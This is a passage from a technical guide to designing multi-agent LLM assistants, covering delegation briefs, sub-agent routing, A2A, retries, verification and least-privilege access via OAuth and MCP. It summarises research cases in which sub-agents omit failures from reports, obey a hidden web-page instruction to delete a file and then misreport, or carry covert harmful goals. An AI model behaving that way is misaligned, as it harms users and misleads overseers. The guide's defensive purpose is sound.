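4. Each sub-agent searches, assesses the results, refines its next query and eventually returns its findings.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it changes its strategy or creates more sub-agents.
6. A separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find the exact place that supports each claim.

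Early versions delegated badly. Some created 50 sub-agents for a simple query, and some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent's instructions were also too short. Given only "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted the instruction reasonably, but none could know what the others were doing.

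Anthropic responded to the excess by adding rules to the prompts about how much effort each kind of task should get. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can have more than ten sub-agents with clearly divided responsibilities. The search for the meeting notes therefore needs one agent and at most ten calls.

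Newer models still need such rules. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't warrant them. Kimi K3 did so in only 16.8%, but it worked alone in half of the tasks where sub-agents would have been appropriate. The researchers judged which tasks warranted sub-agents, so some of the models' choices may have been defensible. Still, a rule that restrains one model could make another too cautious, so the builder should retest the rules after changing models.

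### The delegation brief

Anthropic's remedy for the duplicated searches was a fuller delegation brief. It says each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Here is a poor brief for the Drive agent:

> Get the notes from Tuesday's meeting and share them.

The Drive agent doesn't know which meeting this means, and it may not know which Tuesday. The word "share" is worse. The orchestrator means "return the text to me", but the Drive agent has a tool for sharing files and could reasonably give other people access to the document. A better brief might read:

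> Objective: Find the notes of the budget review held on Tuesday 6 October 2026 from 14:00 to 15:00. I will use them to write a summary for the participants.
>
> Output: Return the file's name, identifier and the full text of the notes. If several files could be the right one, list up to three with a reason for each, and do not choose between them. If you find none, list the searches you tried and any errors.
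>
> Tools and sources: Use only the tools for listing, searching and reading files. Search for the meeting's title first, then its date.
>
> Boundaries: Do not create, share or delete files. Do not write the summary. Stop after ten tool calls.

Stating the purpose in the objective helps the Drive agent judge whether a file is suitable. An agenda for the same meeting would match the title and date but would be useless for a summary. But the boundaries are only instructions, so the Drive agent can still call its deletion tool unless software prevents it.

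Larger projects need more in the brief. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to turn mathematics into proofs a computer can check, the orchestrator also chooses which model each sub-agent runs on, which files it may edit and which it should only read. It can attach background notes, such as a list of statements known to be false, so that sub-agents don't try to prove them again. Sub-agents that work in parallel get separate files to edit so that they don't overwrite each other's work, but no software enforces this convention.

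#### Errors in the brief

A detailed brief can be worse than a short one if the details are wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 for simple facts, including the release years of books and the growth rates of national economies. They compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that had to pass each question to a sub-agent that could search. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrated system 66%.

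Some of the trouble came from orchestrators adding details they didn't have. Asked when the book *The Calamity Club* came out, one orchestrator treated it as a film and told its sub-agent to search for a film of that name. A single agent can make the same mistake, but it may notice when it sees the search results. The sub-agent hadn't seen the original question, so it had no reason to doubt the brief.

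Sub-agents also left failures out of their reports to the orchestrator. One that couldn't open the World Bank's website didn't say so, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. This is why the output section of the Drive brief includes a request for errors, but that may not be enough. When Stojanovska and colleagues instructed sub-agents to report failed retrievals, accuracy improved only a little.

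Stronger models may write better briefs. Srivastava and colleagues used an orchestrator that passed coding work to a sub-agent, and in about 10% of builds the exact names of required data fields were lost in the handoff. The strongest models didn't have this problem.

### A specimen orchestrator prompt

The orchestrator writes its briefs while the system runs, so the builder can only influence them through the orchestrator's own standing instructions. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, publish a complete example. Their orchestrator has one sub-agent that queries a database and another that sends emails. They built it to study how an attack can leak data, but the prompt itself is ordinary. It assigns three duties:

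- Plan: break the request into subtasks and decide which agent handles each. The orchestrator must outline the plan before it delegates.
- Delegate: send each agent "clear, self-contained natural language instructions". They have to be self-contained because neither sub-agent knows that the other exists.
- Integrate: verify the responses, follow up on any that are unclear, and combine them into a polished answer.

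The prompt also lists what each sub-agent takes in and returns. For instance, the email agent takes an address and some information, and returns a confirmation.

This is a good skeleton, but it leaves a lot to the model. It has no limit on effort and no rule about when to consult the user. It requires verification without a standard to verify against, and a confirmation that an email went out can't show whether the content was right. A builder adapting it for the office assistant could add a few lines:

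Before delegating, an orchestrator should write down how it will know that each subtask is complete. The brief it gives each sub-agent should present as fact only what came from the user or a tool, and label anything else as a guess. The brief should also include, word for word, every condition the user has set that affects that subtask. If the task is to email people about a meeting, and two meetings match or the recipients are unclear, the orchestrator should ask the user before any email is sent.

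### How a constraint gets lost

The line about copying conditions guards against a failure that is easy to miss. Suppose the user adds "Don't send anything to the outside contractor until Priya has approved it" to the office request. The contractor attended the meeting, so the Calendar agent returns the contractor's address with the others. If the orchestrator then writes "Email this summary to the following eight participants", it has left out the condition, and the Email agent will follow the brief and email the contractor before Priya has approved the summary.

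The orchestrator can also include the condition but word it too weakly for the sub-agent to treat it as binding. It might write, "Priya normally looks at material for outsiders, but this is urgent." *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of weakening. In one of its cases, a reviewing agent finds that a summary for a vendor lacks a required security approval. The record passed to the next agent describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks for the summary to be sent.

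In experiments by Sun and colleagues, no condition lost its binding force when the record stated it directly. After the record was repeatedly compressed, 97.2% of conditions lost their force, and the final agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the record left the matter for someone else to handle later, the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. The researchers designed these changes to the record to stress the conditions, and they had the final agent treat caveats as non-binding. The percentages therefore demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

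Their repair is more directly useful. They describe a binding condition with four fields: the order to stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do meanwhile. When they restored all four to damaged records, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The order to stop mattered most. With the other three fields restored but not that one, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action, while leaving out any one of the others caused none. For the Email agent, the full condition would be:

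> Do not send the summary to the contractor, because Priya hasn't approved that and only she can. Send it to the other seven participants, and report that the contractor's copy is waiting for her approval.

The orchestrator can copy a condition into a brief only if it recognises the condition, and it may miss that a remark early in the request affects a brief it writes much later. A simple safeguard is to attach the user's original request to every brief. The Email agent could then check its instructions against the user's words and detect that eight recipients is one too many. The request in the office example is a few dozen words long, so attaching it adds very few tokens.

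Attaching the whole history uses far more tokens, and its benefit is uncertain. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares ways of briefing a coding agent that takes over another's unfinished task. The full record of the earlier agent's work made the first prompt much longer than summary notes did. When a Gemma model took over from a Qwen model after the first test results, it solved 52.0% of 75 tasks with the full record and 45.3% with the notes, a difference of five tasks. When one Qwen model took over from another after the first edit, the notes did slightly better, at 52.0% against 50.7%. *AgentX* (2025) describes a middle course in Magentic-One, where every agent receives the fact sheet and the plan but not the other agents' full contexts.

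Even a short request can cause trouble if a sub-agent treats all of it as its own task. The office assistant calls its Calendar agent twice, first to identify Tuesday's meeting and later to book the follow-up. If the first brief includes the full request, the Calendar agent may book the follow-up immediately, before the user has chosen a date, and the second call would then create a duplicate. The request may also include details the Calendar agent doesn't need, such as why the contractor's copy needs approval. The brief should therefore come first, followed by the quoted request as background and a note that the request's conditions apply but its other tasks are handled elsewhere.

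## Choosing sub-agents, running them and checking their results

Once the system has a delegation brief, it has to choose which sub-agent receives it. The choice is easy in the office assistant, because only the Drive agent can read files and only the Email agent can send messages. It is harder when several agents could do the same job, or when the right agent belongs to another company.

### How an orchestrator selects a sub-agent

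The simplest method is to let the orchestrator's model choose, using a short description of each sub-agent. *Lesson 10*, a tutorial for the Strands Agents software kit, says "The docstring is the routing logic." A docstring is the description a programmer writes inside a function. The programmer writes no separate rule for when to use the agent, so a badly worded description has the same effect as a bug. For example, if the Drive agent "finds documents" and the Email agent "finds information people have sent", a request for meeting notes fits both.

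Better descriptions can help a lot. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The result may also apply to sub-agents, because an orchestrator chooses them from the same kind of description.

The builder can instead write fixed rules in ordinary code. The tutorial recommends this when "you can draw the workflow on a whiteboard". These rules are easy to test, but they only cover the cases their author thought of, as with a fixed plan. For example, a rule that sends every request containing "meeting" to the Calendar agent will also send it the request to search for the meeting's notes.

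A third option is a trained router, a separate model that learns from past requests which agent is likely to succeed. Research on routers mostly treats the choice as a trade-off between quality and cost. In a simple version, the router estimates the probability pᵢ(x) that agent i will succeed at request x, and picks the agent with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) × V − cᵢ,

where V is the value of success and cᵢ is the agent's cost. Suppose a cheap agent succeeds 90% of the time for $0.02 and a stronger one 95% of the time for $0.10. For a request worth $1, the cheap agent scores 0.88 and the stronger one 0.85, so the router picks the cheap agent. For a request worth $5 the scores are 4.48 and 4.65, and the choice reverses.

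A router needs a record of past results to learn from, which a new agent doesn't have. With three specialists whose tools don't overlap, the router has nothing to learn, and clear descriptions of the specialists should be enough.

### Finding agents that belong to others

Suppose the follow-up needs a room at a conference centre that runs its own booking agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating work to such agents. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The current version is 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools.

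A2A treats the other agent as a closed box. The caller doesn't see its model, tools, memory or plan, only an agent card and the progress of the task. A booking would go like this:

1. The assistant's software fetches the agent card, a structured file that the conference centre publishes at a fixed place on its website. The card gives the agent's name, description and skills, how to log in, and the connections it accepts.
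2. If the card has a digital signature, the software verifies it. It then decides whether to trust the organisation that signed.
3. The software goes down the card's list of connections, which is in order of preference, and takes the first one it supports.
4. It sends the request and states the protocol version. If it leaves the version out, the other agent assumes the older version 0.3.
5. The booking agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because it needs more information or an authorisation.

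The protocol does little to help choose an agent. A skill on a card is a name with tags and examples, so matching a task to an agent still takes a model or the builder's own routing table, as Ghumare notes. There is also no standard registry to search. A2A Protocol's older guide, *agent discovery*, describes direct configuration, in which the builder gives the software the card or its location. This is enough for a company that deals with one conference centre.

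The cards that do exist vary in quality. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but an organisation can support the protocol without having a working card. Kin Lane's *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026) reports that when he searched for cards to list in a public directory, most did not follow the standard.

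According to Ghumare, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. This claim is narrower than the Linux Foundation's description of signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", and it seems right. A signature doesn't show that the card is accurate, because a company can lie on a card it signs, and even an honest company can overstate what its agent can do.

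Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three of their assistant's specialists behind A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (the record of where data came from) for a second person to check an answer. They would still choose A2A. The office assistant's builder has to add both if a colleague is to check who requested the room and on what basis.

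### How a displayed identity affects selection and trust

An agent's description often includes the name of the model it runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that name changes which agent an orchestrator trusts.

In each task, the orchestrator had four sub-agents and could not inspect or change any files itself. One sub-agent was risky because it had a private goal of ignoring dangers, carrying out an attack or gaining more control. The other three worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a list of the four sub-agents that hid the models' identities, showed them truthfully or falsified them. False lists swapped two model names, presented cheaper models as top models, or presented an outside model as one from the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks let the orchestrator consult any number of sub-agents, while others required exactly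 two or all four.

Combining these settings with 30 scenarios gave 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, each of which paired an orchestrator model with a harness (the software that runs the agents). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid.

The table shows what happened to the risky sub-agent when the list reversed the family labels. The figures come from the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness.

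| Outcome | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtains the risky response | 25.9% of tasks | 74.6% |
| The risky sub-agent gets part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response is the main basis for the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governs what the system does | 18.1% | 25.3% |

In one run, for example, a user asked GLM-5.2 to free disk space with an installed cleaning program, which contained destructive commands. The list described GLM-4.7 as an outsider and GPT-5.6 Luna as a member of GLM-5.2's family. The orchestrator let GLM-4.7 inspect the program and gave GPT-5.6 Luna the job of deleting files. It asked a third sub-agent to check the result only after the deletion.

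The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the label. Seven ways to display identities, three risky goals and three consultation rules made 63 combinations, and each combination always used the same one of four arrangements of models. The nine combinations under a given label therefore can't cover the four arrangements equally, so some of the difference may come from the models behind the labels. That probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 25.9% to 74.6%, but it makes the gaps of seven to eight points in the table's last two rows less certain.

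#### When the evidence contradicts a sub-agent

The main result covers only runs in which some evidence contradicted the risky response. In those runs, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let it govern execution 72.0% of the time on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. When the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

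In tasks where at least one response was unsafe, consulting all four sub-agents cut the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome 25.0% of the time.

Final damage doesn't reliably show how often a system makes these failures. Kimi K3 did the least damage of the eight OpenCode systems, 12.6 out of 100, yet it followed the contradicted response in 92.0% of cases. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the scoring, and its agreement with human experts on 96 runs was good but imperfect (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

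#### Hiding names works better than proving them

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator model. Replacing the names with neutral letters improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures in three harnesses), but it did not reliably reduce final harm, which rose slightly in two harnesses and fell in one.

Proving that the names were genuine increased final harm in all three. In OpenCode, it rose from 17.6 to 24.1. A proven name can only make a model trust the label more, and a genuine model can still have a harmful goal. The same applies to a signed agent card.

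Requiring a fresh check before every change improved six of eight measures in two harnesses but made six worse in OpenClaw, where safer responses often failed to reach the orchestrator. It also raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

For the office assistant, a simple precaution is to leave model names out of the descriptions. The orchestrator needs a description of what the Drive agent does, which is read files, but it doesn't need the name of the company that trained the agent's model.

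### Running the steps in the right order

Suppose the user has named the meeting and given a date for the follow-up, so the Drive agent can look for the notes without waiting for the calendar. Finding the notes takes 20 seconds, looking up the attendees 10, writing and sending the email 15, and booking the follow-up 10. The steps take 55 seconds if they run one after another.

They don't all depend on each other. The email needs the notes and the attendees, and the booking needs only the attendees. A step can start once the last of its inputs is ready, so

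finish time = latest finish time among its inputs + its own duration.

| Step | Waits for | Starts at | Finishes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | Nothing | 0 s | 20 s |
| Look up the attendees | Nothing | 0 s | 10 s |
| Send the email | Notes and attendees | 20 s | 35 s |
| Book the follow-up | Attendees | 10 s | 20 s |

The whole request now takes 35 seconds. The notes and the email form the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the total time. Finding the notes five seconds sooner would therefore shorten the request by five seconds, but a faster booking wouldn't shorten it at all. If the Drive agent had to wait for the calendar, the request would take 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 seconds.

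#### Waiting for every sub-agent or only for the ones needed

Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for each group of sub-agents to finish before it continued. If the office assistant worked this way, the first group would find the notes and the attendees, and the second would send the email and make the booking. The whole task would still take 35 seconds, but the booking would finish at 30 seconds instead of 20.

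The difference shows when a step stalls. If finding the notes takes 120 seconds, the booking in a grouped system finishes at 130 seconds, even though it had everything it needed at 10. An asynchronous system starts each step as soon as its inputs arrive, so the booking still finishes at 20. The email goes out at 135 seconds in both systems.

Anthropic says that running sub-agents asynchronously makes it harder to coordinate results, keep the state consistent and stop errors from spreading between sub-agents. For example, an asynchronous assistant might book a follow-up meeting and send the invitations before the notes show that the group decided against one. But waiting for sub-agents to finish is slower, and it also meant that Anthropic's lead agent could not redirect them while they worked.

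Whichever method the builder chooses, software should hold each step until its inputs have arrived. In one run by Mao and colleagues, the orchestrator told one sub-agent to inspect a downloaded add-on and another to install it. The first sub-agent's result never arrived because the model service had limited its requests. The second sub-agent still installed the add-on, which was malicious. The orchestrator then confirmed only that the expected files existed.

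In A2A, a caller that sends a request to an outside agent waits by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, where the connection may time out. The caller can instead have the request return immediately, then check the task at intervals or receive notifications.

### Retrying without doing things twice

Dropped connections, busy services and restarts can interrupt long tasks. Starting over each time is slow and expensive, so Anthropic built its system to resume from where an error occurred. The system combines automatic retries with checkpoints, which are saved records of the work so far. It also tells the agent when a tool is failing, and Anthropic reports that letting the agent adapt "works surprisingly well".

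A checkpoint must be stored where it will survive the failure it guards against. A2A's software kits keep tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them. Ghumare advises builders to use a database for anything a customer depends on.

Some actions, such as reading the notes, are safe to retry because they are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Sending an email is not idempotent. If the mail server accepts the summary but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the Email agent sees an error and can't tell whether the message went out. A simple retry may then send everyone a second copy.

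A safer procedure separates the intention from the result:

1. Before sending, the software saves the recipients, the text and a unique identifier, and marks the step "about to send".
2. It sends the message once, with the identifier attached.
3. When the confirmation arrives, it marks the step "sent".
4. If no confirmation arrives, or the system restarts while the step still reads "about to send", it looks for the identifier in the sent folder. If the message is there, the step is done.
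5. If it isn't there, the software waits and looks again, since the folder may update late. If it still can't tell, it asks the user.

Some services store the identifier themselves and don't carry out a request with the same identifier twice, so retrying is safe with them.

Notifications need the same protection, because A2A requires agents to try to deliver each one at least once and allows duplicates. If the orchestrator's software sends the email whenever it is notified that the notes are ready, a duplicate notification will trigger a second email. The software should first check whether it has already handled that task.

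### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole request succeeds with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

A check that halves the errors raises each step to 97.5%, and the total to

0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90.

A check raises the success rate only if it leads to a correction. Detecting a mistake without correcting it is still useful because it reveals the failure, but the success rate stays at 81%. The benefit is larger for longer tasks, and with 20 steps the same check raises the overall success rate from 36% to 60%.

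Independence means that a failure in one step makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Real steps rarely behave that way. If all four always failed on the same confusing requests, the total would be 95%. If no two ever failed on the same request, it would be 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%. The true figure must lie between these, so 81% is close to the worst case. The builder can avoid the assumption by measuring how often each step succeeds when all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying those rates gives the exact total. (The 17-fold "error amplification" that Kim and colleagues report is an estimate of wasted work, not a product of this kind.)

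A second agent checking the work may well repeat the first agent's mistake if it uses the same model and reads the same misleading file. In the runs by Mao and colleagues where all four sub-agents responded, the risky response was still preferred in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from one sub-agent of the same family, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. The comparison isn't clean, because the orchestrator had more often consulted the risky sub-agent first in the same-family cases. Still, a check that relies on different evidence has a better chance of catching the error.

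### Where multi-agent systems fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify these failures. Human experts read more than 150 records of multi-agent runs and refined their categories until they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). A model then applied the categories to a larger collection of records from seven frameworks. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

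| Group | Kinds of failure | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The Drive agent runs the same search again and again |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The Calendar agent knows of two Tuesday meetings but reports one |
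| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | The orchestrator accepts "email sent" without looking at the recipients |

System design accounted for a little over 40% of the failures, misalignment between agents for about a third, and verification for under a quarter. These shares depend on the systems and tasks studied, and most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or models of its generation, so the shares may not hold for a system built today.

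In many of the verification failures, an agent checked the work but not thoroughly enough. In one example, agents wrote a chess program and a reviewing agent passed it because the code compiled, but no agent tested whether the program followed the rules of chess.

Later studies have found several of the same failures without using the taxonomy. Stojanovska and colleagues found sub-agents that left failed searches out of their reports, which would count as withholding information under MAST. The add-on that nobody inspected is an example of incomplete verification. These findings support using MAST as a checklist, but they can't confirm the 2025 shares.

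### Checking the mailbox instead of the report

The Email agent can report that it has sent the summary even when sending failed. It may have misread an error message, or an attacker may have planted a false status report in something it read. The sent folder is better evidence because the mail system, not the agent, records each message there when it goes out.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose 95% of emails go out correctly, and the agent reports success every time that happens but also in 80% of failures. After hearing "sent", the probability of success is

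0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 96%,

barely higher than before. Suppose instead that a check of the sent folder passes 99% of correct emails and only 2% of incorrect ones. After a pass, the probability is about 99.9%.

Asking a second agent to confirm the work doesn't help if that agent checks the wrong thing. In another run by Mao and colleagues, a user asked for Python advice from a local web page, which also contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent read the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then sent a second sub-agent to verify the result. This sub-agent confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, but it also followed the deletion instruction. The record of the run contradicted both sub-agents' reports, but the orchestrator accepted them and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file. The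 orchestrator couldn't see any model's identity in this run, so brand names can't explain its misplaced trust.

The check had covered only what the user asked for. A check for other changes would have revealed the deletion. For the office request, ordinary software with read access could apply the plan's completion tests for the email and the booking. It could also compare the mailbox, calendar and files before and after the work to confirm that no other messages were sent, no other events changed, and no files were deleted or newly shared.

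The "before" copy matters because it gives a checker something to compare the file with. In a different run, a sub-agent changed a phone number in a contacts file while reading it. A second sub-agent noticed that the number looked odd but had only the altered file to check, and the orchestrator passed the wrong number on to the user.

Checking an email after it has been sent is also too late. Mao and colleagues found that once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. The software should therefore compare the recipients and text with the user's request before it sends anything, then use the sent folder to confirm that the same message went out. A person or another agent still has to read the summary alongside the notes, because neither comparison can show whether it is faithful to them.

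## Deciding what each agent may reach: email, files and external APIs

The Email agent in MultiAgentDojo has nine tools, but the office request needs only the one that sends email. An attacker who misleads the agent could use the other eight to search the mailbox or delete messages. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its task requires.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the opposite condition "excessive agency". Its 2025 list for language-model applications gives three causes. An agent may have tools it doesn't need, such as one for deleting files. A tool's credential may permit more than its job requires, as when a file reader logs in with an account that can also write. Or the agent may take harmful actions without anyone confirming them. The builder can deal with the first two causes before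 the system handles its first request.

Limiting an agent's access also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. *The modern attack chain*, an opinion piece from the security company Material published in Help Net Security, argues that an agent with too much access can move from an inbox to Drive and on to other services much as an intruder would, even with no attacker involved.

### From the task to an access table

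It is easiest to begin with operations, because "access to Drive" covers both reading a file and deleting it. The office request needs five:

1. Read Tuesday's event, to get the meeting's title and participants.
2. Search the files for the notes.
3. Read the notes.
4. Send the summary.
5. Create the follow-up event.

The first three only read. The last two have effects outside the system, and nobody can take back a sent email. Creating an event can also send email, because calendar services can email every participant an invitation with a description that may contain any text. An attacker who controlled the participants and the description could use the invitation to send the notes outside the company.

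The five operations need 5 of the 24 tools. The orchestrator still has none of its own.

| Agent | Keeps | Loses | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | Sending (1 of 9 tools) | Reading, searching and deleting mail | One message, only to approved participants of Tuesday's meeting |
| Calendar agent | Reading and creating events (2 of 7) | Cancelling and rescheduling events | Reads 6 October and the day of the follow-up; creates one event, for the same participants |
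| Drive agent | Searching and reading files (2 of 8) | Listing, creating, sharing and deleting files | Only the folder for meeting notes |

Software has to be able to check each limit in the last column. For example, code can check whether an address is on a list or a file is in a particular folder, but it can't apply a rule such as "send only what is relevant".

The limit on recipients can also enforce conditions that the model leaves out. Suppose the invitation lists eight people, including the outside contractor who has to wait for Priya's approval. The software can take the addresses from the calendar record, allow those at the company's domain, and hold any others until the user confirms them. This holds back the contractor's copy even if the orchestrator omits the condition from its brief, as well as any copy addressed to a stranger who has got onto the list of participants.

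With a table this restrictive, the Email agent can no longer search for notes sent as a message if the Drive agent finds nothing. The builder could grant mailbox search in advance, which exposes the mailbox on every request, or let the system ask for access when needed. Asking is better if the notes are rarely missing from Drive.

The software that checks the sent folder against the plan has to read that folder, even though the Email agent doesn't, so the builder should give the checking software its own credential. Letting ordinary code read the mailbox to compare addresses is much less risky than letting a model read it, because the code doesn't follow instructions it finds in a message.

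### What an OAuth scope covers

OAuth is an open standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. The user logs in to the service, sees what access the application is requesting, and agrees or refuses. If the user agrees, the application gets an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Each token has one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a mailbox without sending from it.

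Google's scopes for mail, calendar and files show how close a credential can come to the access table.

| Operation | A suitable Google scope | What the scope also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read Tuesday's event | calendar.events.readonly | Reading the events on all the user's calendars |
| Create the follow-up | calendar.events | Changing and deleting events |
| Search and read the notes | drive.readonly | Reading every file the user can open |
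| Send the summary | gmail.send | Sending any message to anyone |

All four scopes allow more than the operation needs. The mail scope is the best fit, because it gives no access to existing messages. The calendar scope is the worst, because it lets an application delete events as well as create them. Google has a narrower scope for files, drive.file, which covers only those that the application created or the user opened with it. That would be ideal if the user picked out the notes, but here the Drive agent has to find them.

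The remaining limits therefore have to be in the software that runs the tools. It makes sense to restrict both the tools and the credential. If the builder only removes the deletion tool, the agent can't delete files, but somebody who steals a credential that allows deletion can. If the builder only narrows the credential, a thief can do less with it, but the Drive agent can still read files outside the notes folder.

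When the agent acts for a user, the operations it can carry out are those in

U ∩ S ∩ P,

where U is what the user may do in the service, S is what the token's scopes permit, and P is what the builder's software lets through. For the summary, U and S both include sending to anyone, while P includes only one message to seven people. Each set can take operations away but can't add any, so a mistake in one of them doesn't necessarily expose anything.

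Labels on tools shouldn't determine what an agent may reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but AuthZed, a company that sells authorisation software, points out that these hints describe risk for the user interface and don't enforce anything. If a provider carelessly marked a deletion tool as read-only, the tool could still delete data.

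### Whose identity the agent uses

The set U depends on whose account the agent uses. With delegated identity, the agent acts as the user who made the request. Google Drive then applies its own permissions, so if Alice can't open the board's papers, her assistant can't either, and the service can record the access under her name. But the assistant starts with access to everything Alice can open, including years of files unrelated to Tuesday's meeting, so the scopes and the builder's software have to narrow that access.

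The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and is used by the assistant for everybody. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* gives an example in which Alice may read only her own files, but the server behind her assistant has an account that can read every file in the organisation. If somebody gets the server to use that account for Alice's request, it could return files she may not see. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its caller uses that authority on the caller's behalf.

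The server can prevent this by checking Alice's rights itself. But the server then has to repeat every decision the service would normally make, "against a permissions model it does not own" (tianpan.co blog post, 2026). If somebody stops sharing a folder with Alice, for example, the server will keep letting her in until it detects the change.

Default settings can make a service account more powerful than its owner realises. In a research exercise, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team compromised a single service agent (an account the platform itself uses) on Google's Vertex AI. The agent's default permissions gave the researchers privileged access to data in a customer's project, and to restricted images and source code in one of Google's own projects. Google then revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses such accounts.

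Service accounts suit work that isn't done on a user's behalf, such as a nightly job that publishes room bookings. The account for that job should have access only to the room-booking calendar. The office request comes from a person and concerns that person's own mail, calendar and files, so delegated identity is the better choice.

### How long access lasts

A thief who takes a token at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime, which is 30 minutes for a token that lasts an hour and 45 days for one that lasts 90 days. Some systems have each user create a personal access token and then store it indefinitely. According to the blog post on tianpan.co, this gives a correct record of who did what, but creates a store of credentials without proper expiry or revocation.

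When an access token expires after an hour, the application can avoid asking the user to log in again by using a refresh token, a second credential that it exchanges for a new access token. A thief who gets the refresh token can also exchange it, so the one-hour limit mainly helps when only the access token leaks, for instance into a log.

The office request takes about a minute and the user is there to approve access, so the assistant doesn't need a refresh token. An assistant that prepares summaries overnight does need one, and the builder should store it away from the software that runs the tools. In either case, the software should revoke access when the task ends, because an unneeded token can still be stolen.

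### The authorisation rules of MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent's software obtains a token for an external tool server. It belongs to the revision of 28 July 2026, the one now in force, and uses a selected part of OAuth 2.1. If the Drive agent's tools were on an MCP server, the process would be as follows:

1. The assistant's software, the client, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with error 401 and should name the scope it requires, such as files:read.
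2. The client looks up which authorisation server issues tokens for this tool server, and identifies itself there.
3. It opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the scopes and the exact tool server for which the client wants the token.
4. If the user agrees, the authorisation server returns a one-time code. The client checks that the answer came from the server it expected, and exchanges the code for a token. To do so it must supply a secret from the start of the process, so that somebody who intercepts the code can't use it.
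5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the tool server checks that the token is valid and was meant for it.

If a client later needs an operation its token doesn't cover, the server should answer with error 403 and name all the scopes the operation requires, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. The client then asks for a broader token and tries again, but no more than a few times. This process, called step-up authorisation, would let the office assistant ask for mailbox search only after the Drive agent had failed to find the notes.

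Two details of these rules work against least privilege. The broader token combines the new scopes with the ones the client already requested, so access grows during a session and no step reduces it. And if a server doesn't name a scope in step 1, the client should ask for every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but a carelessly configured server could list everything. A builder can guard against both problems by setting a maximum set of scopes for each agent and preventing the client from requesting more.

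The specification distinguishes between requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should"). The table adds several rules from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Rule | Strength | Effect in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
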